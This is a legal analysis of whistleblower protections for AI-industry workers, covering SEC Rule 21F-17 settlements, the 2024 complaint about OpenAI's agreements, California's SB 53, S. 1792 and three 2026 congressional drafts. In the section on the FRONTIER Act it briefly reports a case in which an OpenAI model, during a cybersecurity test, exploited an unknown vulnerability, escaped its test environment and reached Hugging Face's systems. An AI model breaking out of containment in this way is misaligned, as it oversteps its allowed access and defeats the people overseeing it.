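The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and unfair competition, gave the GAO more direct evidence. FTC officials said that some potential informants had told them they couldn't talk because of a nondisclosure agreement, and that some had refused to cooperate or limited their cooperation. Others answered the FTC's questions only after alerting the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its story. The FTC has published statements that terms impeding its investigations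 are unenforceable, one in 2023 about its competition cases and one in 2024 about franchises. An informant who has not read those statements, or does not want to test them in court, may still obey the agreement.

Of the four agencies, only the SEC reported taking direct action against restrictive agreements. OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints for the Labor Department, told the GAO that it acts against a nondisclosure agreement only if the employer uses the agreement to retaliate.

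### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

Under Rule 21F-17, nobody may "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible securities law violation. The current text, in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids actions that include enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It exempts certain agreements about lawyers' confidential work for their clients.

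The SEC brought its first case over restrictive wording in April 2015, against KBR, an engineering company in Houston. *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) describes a form that KBR's investigators had employees sign before interviewing them about suspected misconduct. The form forbade employees to discuss the interview without permission from the company's legal department, and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC was not aware of anyone the form had kept from contacting the agency, or of any attempt by KBR to enforce the form. It still found a violation because it considered the wording itself enough to impede reports.

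The SEC's announcement of the case, *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), referred to a "potential chilling effect". The SEC doesn't have to identify someone whom a clause silenced. This makes practical sense, since a regulator can't easily find people who never contacted it, and the SEC could seldom use the rule if it had to find them.

KBR paid $130,000 and added a paragraph to the form to tell employees that they could report possible violations of federal law to any agency or to Congress, without asking the legal department or telling the company. KBR also agreed to try to contact everyone in the United States who had signed the old form since August 2011.

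Later orders covered other kinds of agreement, and some of the penalties were much larger. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 (SEC, 2023). It had made new employees promise not to give outsiders confidential information, with no exception for reports to the SEC. It had also required about 400 departing employees to affirm that they had filed no complaint with any government body, or lose deferred pay and other benefits sometimes worth millions of dollars. Someone who had already complained had to lie, give up the money or reveal the complaint. In 2017 the firm e-mailed all its staff to say that they were free to contact regulators, but it did not add this to its employment agreements until 2019 or to its releases until 2023.

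The largest penalty so far was for agreements with customers. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the bank's securities arm asked hundreds of clients to sign confidentiality agreements when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. The rule covered these clients because it protects "an individual", whether or not that person works for the company.

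In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over separation agreements that about 148 people had signed. The agreements expressly allowed signers to report to the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). Foot Locker had started removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it, but had missed some of its templates. Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement with Facebook contained a similar waiver.

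The rule also applies to private companies and to agreements with people who are not employees. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes that one of the 2023 orders was against a private company, Monolith Resources. In 2024 the SEC objected to an agreement that let a consultant make certain disclosures only after notifying the company, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Reaches Three Separate Resolutions In Continued Focus On Whistleblowers*.

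The GAO counted 32 actions that the SEC had brought by November 2024 over efforts to impede reports, including a record 11 in fiscal year 2024. The pace has since slowed. The Foot Locker case was the first of its kind under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, according to *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). *SEC Enforcement* (Ervine, 2026) quotes a law firm's view that the current commission may be less active but will still pursue clear violations.

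No court has decided whether the SEC reads its rule correctly, because every company has settled. A company that challenged the SEC's reading could point out that both of the rule's examples involve enforcement, and argue that an unused clause impedes nobody. The SEC would answer that the rule forbids "any action", and that asking someone to sign a threatening clause is an action. The SEC has the stronger argument, but a law that expressly forbade making such agreements would avoid the dispute.

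More important for AI workers, the rule protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. If a laboratory told investors that its model had passed safety tests it had failed, it could not lawfully stop an engineer from reporting that to the SEC. But if the model was dangerous and the laboratory had misled nobody, the rule would not help her report the danger to Congress or a public safety agency. A laboratory could comply by adding an exception for the SEC and leaving the rest of its agreement unchanged.

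### The complaint about OpenAI

Whistleblowers used the rule against OpenAI in 2024, weeks after the company dropped the non-disparagement terms in its exit agreements. They filed a formal complaint with the SEC and, on 1 July, wrote to Gary Gensler, then its chair. The letter was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reported the letter's allegations that OpenAI had required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had barred them from collecting government rewards.

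If the allegations were true, OpenAI would have had trouble distinguishing its terms from those in the SEC's other cases. KBR had also required permission, and Foot Locker would later pay a penalty for a waiver of rewards. Being private would probably not have protected OpenAI either, given the SEC's order against Monolith, another private company.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy of the letter, wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August, concerned that OpenAI's agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). A spokesperson responded that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Such a policy would help a worker who knew about it, but it might not satisfy the SEC. D. E. Shaw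 had also told its staff that they could talk to regulators, and it still paid a penalty because its contracts did not say so.

The SEC has issued no publicly known order against OpenAI over the complaint. The SEC can close an investigation, or keep one open for years, without announcing it, so the lack of a known order does not show that the agency rejected the allegations.

The episode influenced the AI bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, cites the letter to Altman as part of the bill's background. But the bill Grassley introduced nine months later does not contain the kind of rule the complaint relied on.

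### California's SB 53

SB 53 forbids the developer of a frontier model to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. The employee may take the report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The report must concern either a breach of the law's own transparency rules or a danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A second clause forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making reports protected by California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

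A "covered employee" is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The definition clearly includes the head of a laboratory's safety testing team. It probably leaves out an engineer who works on the billing system, a recruiter, and a product manager who happens to see the test results. It leaves out contractors and does not mention former employees.

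Earlier drafts of the California law covered more people, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong for the safety staff who remain covered. But workers outside the safety team may be the only ones willing to speak, since they do not depend on its managers for promotion. Defining coverage by job duties also gives a company grounds to dispute whether a worker is covered in every case.

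The ban on contracts applies to a contract that "prevents" a disclosure, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a clause no court would enforce, because such a clause prevents nothing. The SEC's word, "impede", is better because a clause can make reporting harder without making it impossible. A court should still reject the company's argument, since it would limit the ban to the few contracts that would otherwise be valid.

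SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work and to new and remote staff, or in writing at least once a year. The GAO explains that an earlier California law, the Silenced No More Act, has since 2022 forbidden non-disparagement terms that would stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and has required non-disparagement agreements to state the employee's right to disclose such acts. That law covers every employee but does not clearly protect disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

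### How the two laws compare with the bill

| | Rule 21F-17 | SB 53 | AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Any individual | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Who must comply | Any person | Developers of frontier models | Anyone in commerce who pays a covered individual for work |
| Protected subject | Possible breaches of securities law | Catastrophic risks and certain legal violations | AI security lapses, breaches of federal law, and substantial dangers |
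| When a clause breaks the law | When it impedes a report, even if nobody enforces it | When the developer adopts it or agrees to it | Not by itself; the employer must retaliate |

Suppose three people at a California laboratory sign an agreement not to discuss safety tests with any government agency without the legal department's consent. One manages the tests, one is an engineer on the billing system, and one is a freelance red-teamer. All three learn that the laboratory's new model helps users make a nerve agent.

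SB 53 forbids the laboratory from making the test manager sign, but it doesn't protect the engineer or the red-teamer. The engineer could turn to California's general whistleblower law, which forbids policies that stop any employee from reporting lawbreaking to an agency, but the laboratory may not have broken any law. The SEC could object to all three agreements because they make no exception for reports to the SEC. Even if the laboratory then added that exception, the three people would be no freer to warn a public health agency.

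The AI bill would protect all three once they had reported the danger to an agency, provided they reasonably believed the laboratory had failed to respond appropriately. Until then, the laboratory could lawfully keep the agreement in force. The bill would therefore do more than SB 53 for a red-teamer who knew her rights, but less for a test manager who believed what the agreement said.

An outside evaluator whose charity tests a laboratory's models without charge probably could not use the AI bill against the laboratory, because the laboratory does not pay her. Rule 21F-17 can apply whether or not she is paid. If her access agreement forbade her to contact the SEC, the laboratory could be liable under the rule, as J.P. Morgan was for its agreements with clients.

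### Adding such a rule to the bill

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. Their draft would forbid an employer to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity, including by imposing, maintaining, enforcing or threatening to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict such activity". They argue that section 3(c) helps people who know their rights and are willing to take risks, while a larger group stays silent because they think a contract forbids them to speak.

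The GAO's evidence supports this argument, though it cannot show how large the silent group is. The draft also improves on the SEC's rule in two ways. It would cover reports to every recipient the bill protects, including Congress and the worker's own supervisor. And because it mentions "imposing" and "maintaining" an agreement, a company could not argue that an unused clause is harmless. "Maintaining" would also cover agreements workers signed before the law passed, so companies would have to correct those, as KBR did.

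One objection is that the ban would burden ordinary confidentiality terms, since companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. KBR (2015) said it had used its form only to protect the integrity and confidentiality of privileged internal investigations, which witnesses can seriously damage by comparing stories. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* warns that companies can break the SEC's rule unintentionally. Pillsbury points out that Foot Locker paid a penalty even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors and the company had already taken steps to correct the problem.

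KBR's settlement resolves much of this, because the company kept its confidentiality form and only added a paragraph about reports to the government. An AI lab could do the same and still forbid staff to give training methods to competitors or test results to newspapers. Rewriting a template costs little, though finding and notifying hundreds of former workers would cost more.

The objection is much stronger for employers outside the AI industry. The bill binds almost any business with a paid worker, so a dentist who uses AI to read X-rays would break the proposed rule by having a receptionist sign a standard nondisclosure agreement from the internet, even without taking action against anyone. The word "discourage" is also too vague. A manager who asked staff to raise problems within the company before going to an agency might be discouraging a protected report, or might be trying to fix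 the problem quickly. The draft also lacks the SEC rule's exception for lawyers, who have professional duties of confidentiality.

Lawmakers would also need to consider how to enforce a ban on silencing agreements. The SEC can investigate a company's contracts on its own initiative and impose a penalty. The AI bill relies on workers to complain about retaliation, and its main remedies, reinstatement and double back pay, would not help someone who has signed an agreement but not faced retaliation. Section 3(b) also provides relief only for violations of section 3(a), so a ban placed elsewhere in the bill might have no remedy.

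Gitau and colleagues separately propose fining organisations up to 1 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation of section 3(a). If Congress put the new ban in that section, and each signed agreement counted as a violation, the maximum fine for 100 agreements would equal a year's revenue. Regulators would be unlikely to ask for that much, but the threat would encourage companies to fight cases they now settle.

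Congress could get most of the benefit with a narrower rule that forbids terms a reasonable worker would understand to restrict protected reports, drops the word "discourage", and exempts lawyers' duties to their clients. The Labor Department could publish a standard paragraph like KBR's, and any employer that included it prominently and did not contradict it elsewhere would comply. The department would need the power to examine agreements without waiting for a complaint, order a company to correct them and notify the people who had signed, and fine it if it refused. It could reserve immediate fines for AI developers, which have lawyers and know what their staff might report, and give small businesses a chance to fix their templates first.

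Even with the standard paragraph in its exit papers, a laboratory could make vested equity conditional on a promise never to criticise it in public, as OpenAI did until 2024.

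## Three federal texts of 2026 compared with the bill

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress wrote three more texts that an AI worker might hope to rely on. At the start of June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose section 113 concerns whistleblowers. On 24 June, Senators Grassley and Coons filed Amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Obernolte also wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, on federal oversight of the most powerful models.

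The table compares the terms of the three texts with those of S. 1792. Its entries for the amendment are based on Sayidali and colleagues, who call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to the bill's.

| | Who is covered | Who is bound | What cannot be waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | "an employee, including a former employee" and "an independent contractor, including a former independent contractor" | Any person in commerce who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" for work | Rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered", including by an agreement to arbitrate "prior to seeking relief" |
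| Amendment 6115 | Reportedly almost the same as S. 1792 | Reportedly almost the same | Reportedly almost the same |
| Section 113 of the June draft | The same words as S. 1792 | A person in commerce that "pays compensation to a covered individual" for work | The same rule, with "before seeking relief" |
| FRONTIER Act, sections 2 to 4 | No class of protected workers | Frontier developers, but with no duty concerning retaliation | No rule |

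### The amendment to the defence bill

The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists Amendment 6115 among more than 230 that senators filed to the defence bill, S. 4784. The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which means it remains available and has not been rejected. It has no effect unless the Senate adopts it or the negotiators put its wording into the final bill. On 13 July, the Congressional Record (2026) still described other amendments to S. 4784 as "intended to be proposed".

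In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also wrote that this version "strengthens" the federal approach by protecting contractors as well as employees. But S. 1792 already covers current and former contractors, so they were most likely still comparing the federal proposals with California's SB 53, which they had just criticised and which leaves contractors out. They credit the amendment with "meaningful remedies" too, though S. 1792 already offers reinstatement and double back pay.

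If the amendment repeats the bill's definitions, it would not change the result for any of the workers discussed so far, but a small change in the wording could. If the final defence bill protected "an independent contractor" and left out the words about former ones, a company could argue that a tester lost her protection on the day her contract ended. Courts in Robinson and Potts treated former workers differently under statutes that did not mention them.

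### Section 113 and its official summary

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes section 113 in two sentences. According to the summary, the section prohibits "AI companies" from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law". The summary doesn't mention former workers, waivers or arbitration, but the draft's full text keeps all three, in almost the same words as S. 1792.

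The full text also binds more employers than the summary suggests. Other parts of the draft apply only to a "frontier developer", which must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $50 million in annual revenue, or to a "large" one, which must have more than $500 million. Section 113 uses neither term. Its definition of an employer, like the bill's, sets no minimum size and does not require the business to develop AI, so it would bind a start-up with twelve staff.

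The two definitions of an employer differ only in minor wording. For example, S. 1792 has "any person" and "any compensation" where section 113 has "a person" and "compensation". This should not matter, because section 113 sets no minimum payment. A change to the definition of AI could matter more. S. 1792 excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as map navigation systems, and section 113 does not. If a driver reported a delivery company for ordering its drivers to follow a navigation app's routes even when this took them past the federal limit on driving hours, the company could argue under S. 1792 that the app is not the kind of AI the law covers. It could not use that argument under section 113.

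Section 113 copies both the strengths and weaknesses of the waiver rule in S. 1792. Neither text includes the Sarbanes-Oxley sentence on pre-dispute arbitration agreements or forbids a company from asking for a silencing agreement.

The draft would make the position of outside evaluators more important, because it would require large frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department to examine their safety procedures. An auditor's employee would have a claim against the audit firm if it punished her for a protected report, because the firm pays her. The draft gives licensed firms immunity from claims over catastrophes that a model causes, but not from retaliation claims. If the developer pressed the firm to take her off the audit, she would probably have no claim against the developer, just as under S. 1792.

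### A former contractor who reports a lawful danger

Suppose a freelance biologist tested a model for a start-up with twelve staff, under a contract that ended in March. She found that the model would help users make a toxin and told the company. It did nothing, and no law required it to act. In June she reports the danger to a federal health agency. The start-up finds out and warns two other AI companies not to hire her. Her contract has nondisclosure and arbitration clauses.

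She would probably have a claim under S. 1792. She is a former independent contractor whom the start-up paid for work, although the company might argue that it no longer "pays" her. The bill forbids blacklisting. It also covers a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and a company that did nothing would struggle to show that her belief in such a danger was unreasonable. The nondisclosure clause would not be a defence. The result would be the same under Amendment 6115 if its wording matches.

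Section 113 treats the biologist and the start-up as S. 1792 does, but its definition of an "AI violation" includes only breaches of federal law. It leaves out the second half of the bill's definition, on dangers, and does not mention AI security vulnerabilities. The biologist would have no claim under that definition alone.

However, the U.S. House of Representatives draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of section 2302(b) of title 5, which the official summary does not mention. Both are part of the law that protects federal employees who blow the whistle. One covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Gitau and colleagues point out that protection under that law does not depend on whether the employer responded appropriately. If that paragraph applies to the biologist, her case is easier than under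 S. 1792, because the start-up could not use its response as a defense.

The start-up would reply that a private contractor cannot make a disclosure "under" a law that protects only government workers. The biologist could answer that this reading would give the phrase almost no effect. Section 113 applies to employers that are "persons", a term that ordinarily excludes federal agencies, so the people it protects mostly work outside the government. On her reading, the draft takes the list of protected subjects from the federal employees' law and applies it to everyone section 113 covers.

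The biologist has the better argument, but the borrowed list isn't limited to AI, so her reading could also protect a cook who reports a restaurant's blocked fire exit. A judge might doubt that Congress would put a general whistleblower law for private employers into one clause of an AI bill. The judge could then limit the clause to disclosures about AI, which would still protect the biologist, or accept the start-up's reading, which would leave her unprotected. Congress could remove the risk by adding substantial and specific dangers from AI to the definition of an AI violation.

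If the cross-reference extends to private workers, it would also give them rights that S. 1792 lacks. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal employees' law protects people who refuse an unlawful order or help someone else make a disclosure. It also covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation", which could include state AI laws. They want to add these protections to S. 1792, among other changes, so the draft may already contain several of their amendments by reference.

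The draft would still give weaker protection to reports about security, because its paragraph on dangers refers to public health and safety, not national security. If the biologist had instead found that outsiders could copy a state-of-the-art model from the company's servers, S. 1792 would protect her report because it concerned an AI security vulnerability. Under section 113, she would have to connect the lapse to a breach of federal law or a danger to the public.

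### The FRONTIER Act's reporting channel

The FRONTIER Act reuses much of the June draft's material on safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors. The June draft also put whistleblower protection in the same subtitle as those duties. But the FRONTIER Act's definitions do not include a protected worker or an employer, and section 4, which sets up its reporting system, does not forbid retaliation.

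Section 4 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a mechanism through which a developer "or member of the public", including a former contractor, could report a critical safety incident in confidence. The department would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. It would also have to limit access to the reports to staff who need the information.

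The biologist probably could not use this channel. It accepts reports about frontier models, and a start-up's model would ordinarily fall well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model might qualify if the start-up had adapted someone else's very large model, because the count includes the computing used in the original training. Even then, a "critical safety incident" generally means that something has already gone wrong, such as a theft of model weights, a loss of control or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that would help someone make a toxin, but has not yet done so, does not clearly fit.

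Sayidali and colleagues describe a real case with the same timing problem. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A witness could have reported this afterwards as a loss of control, but an employee who saw the weakness a week earlier could have reported only a danger, because no incident had happened yet. S. 1792 would protect that employee's warning if the danger was substantial and specific and the company had not responded appropriately.

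If the start-up blacklisted the biologist for using the channel, section 4 would give her no claim. A developer that violates section 4 faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but retaliation does not count as a violation. Confidentiality would protect her only until the company identified her, which would not take long in a firm with twelve staff. Section 4 also would not stop the start-up from enforcing her nondisclosure clause. She would need a separate law, such as S. 1792, for protection.

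The lack of a rule on waivers also matters for auditors. Section 4 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year, and lets them impose "confidentiality requirements" and limits on copying or taking notes. The auditor's report goes to the developer, which sends the government a redacted copy. An auditor who thought the redactions hid a danger might believe the confidentiality terms barred her from telling anyone, because section 4 makes no exception for reports to an agency. The government can demand access to the report, but it would first have to suspect something was missing, and the copy it received could still have redactions.

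The FRONTIER Act would be much more useful to workers if Congress passed it together with S. 1792. The FRONTIER Act would create new federal violations, such as knowingly publishing a false risk assessment, and S. 1792 would protect the people who reported them.

### State protections under the June draft

S. 1792 has no clause that overrides state law, but section 121 of the June draft would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Section 121's ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 113 has no end date.

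Most state whistleblower protections would remain in force. Section 121 exempts laws of general applicability and preserves common-law remedies, such as a claim for wrongful dismissal. Workers could therefore still use California's general whistleblower statute. A general New York whistleblower law would also remain in force. Sayidali and colleagues mention New York as an exception among the states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

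SB 53 is more exposed because it applies specifically to frontier developers. A laboratory could argue that SB 53's whistleblower clauses are part of California's system for regulating how companies develop models. A worker would answer that a ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff. The draft's definition of "development" supports the worker, since it refers to acts such as setting training objectives, training a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy, and dismissing an employee is not that kind of act.

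Even if the whistleblower clauses survived, they could protect fewer reports. SB 53 protects workers who report breaches of its transparency rules. If section 121 displaced the rules that apply before a model's release, there would be no breach of them to report, and a worker would have to show a danger from a catastrophic risk to be protected. State rules that apply after a model is deployed would remain in force.

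The biologist would lose nothing if a court held that section 121 displaced SB 53's whistleblower clauses, because SB 53 does not cover contractors. But a safety manager at a large California laboratory could lose protection she has today. SB 53 protects her if she warns the state's attorney general that an unreleased model poses a catastrophic risk, even if the laboratory has broken no law. Without those clauses, she would have to rely on section 113, and a court might decide that that section's reference to the federal employees' law does not apply to her, which could leave her with less protection than she had before Congress acted.
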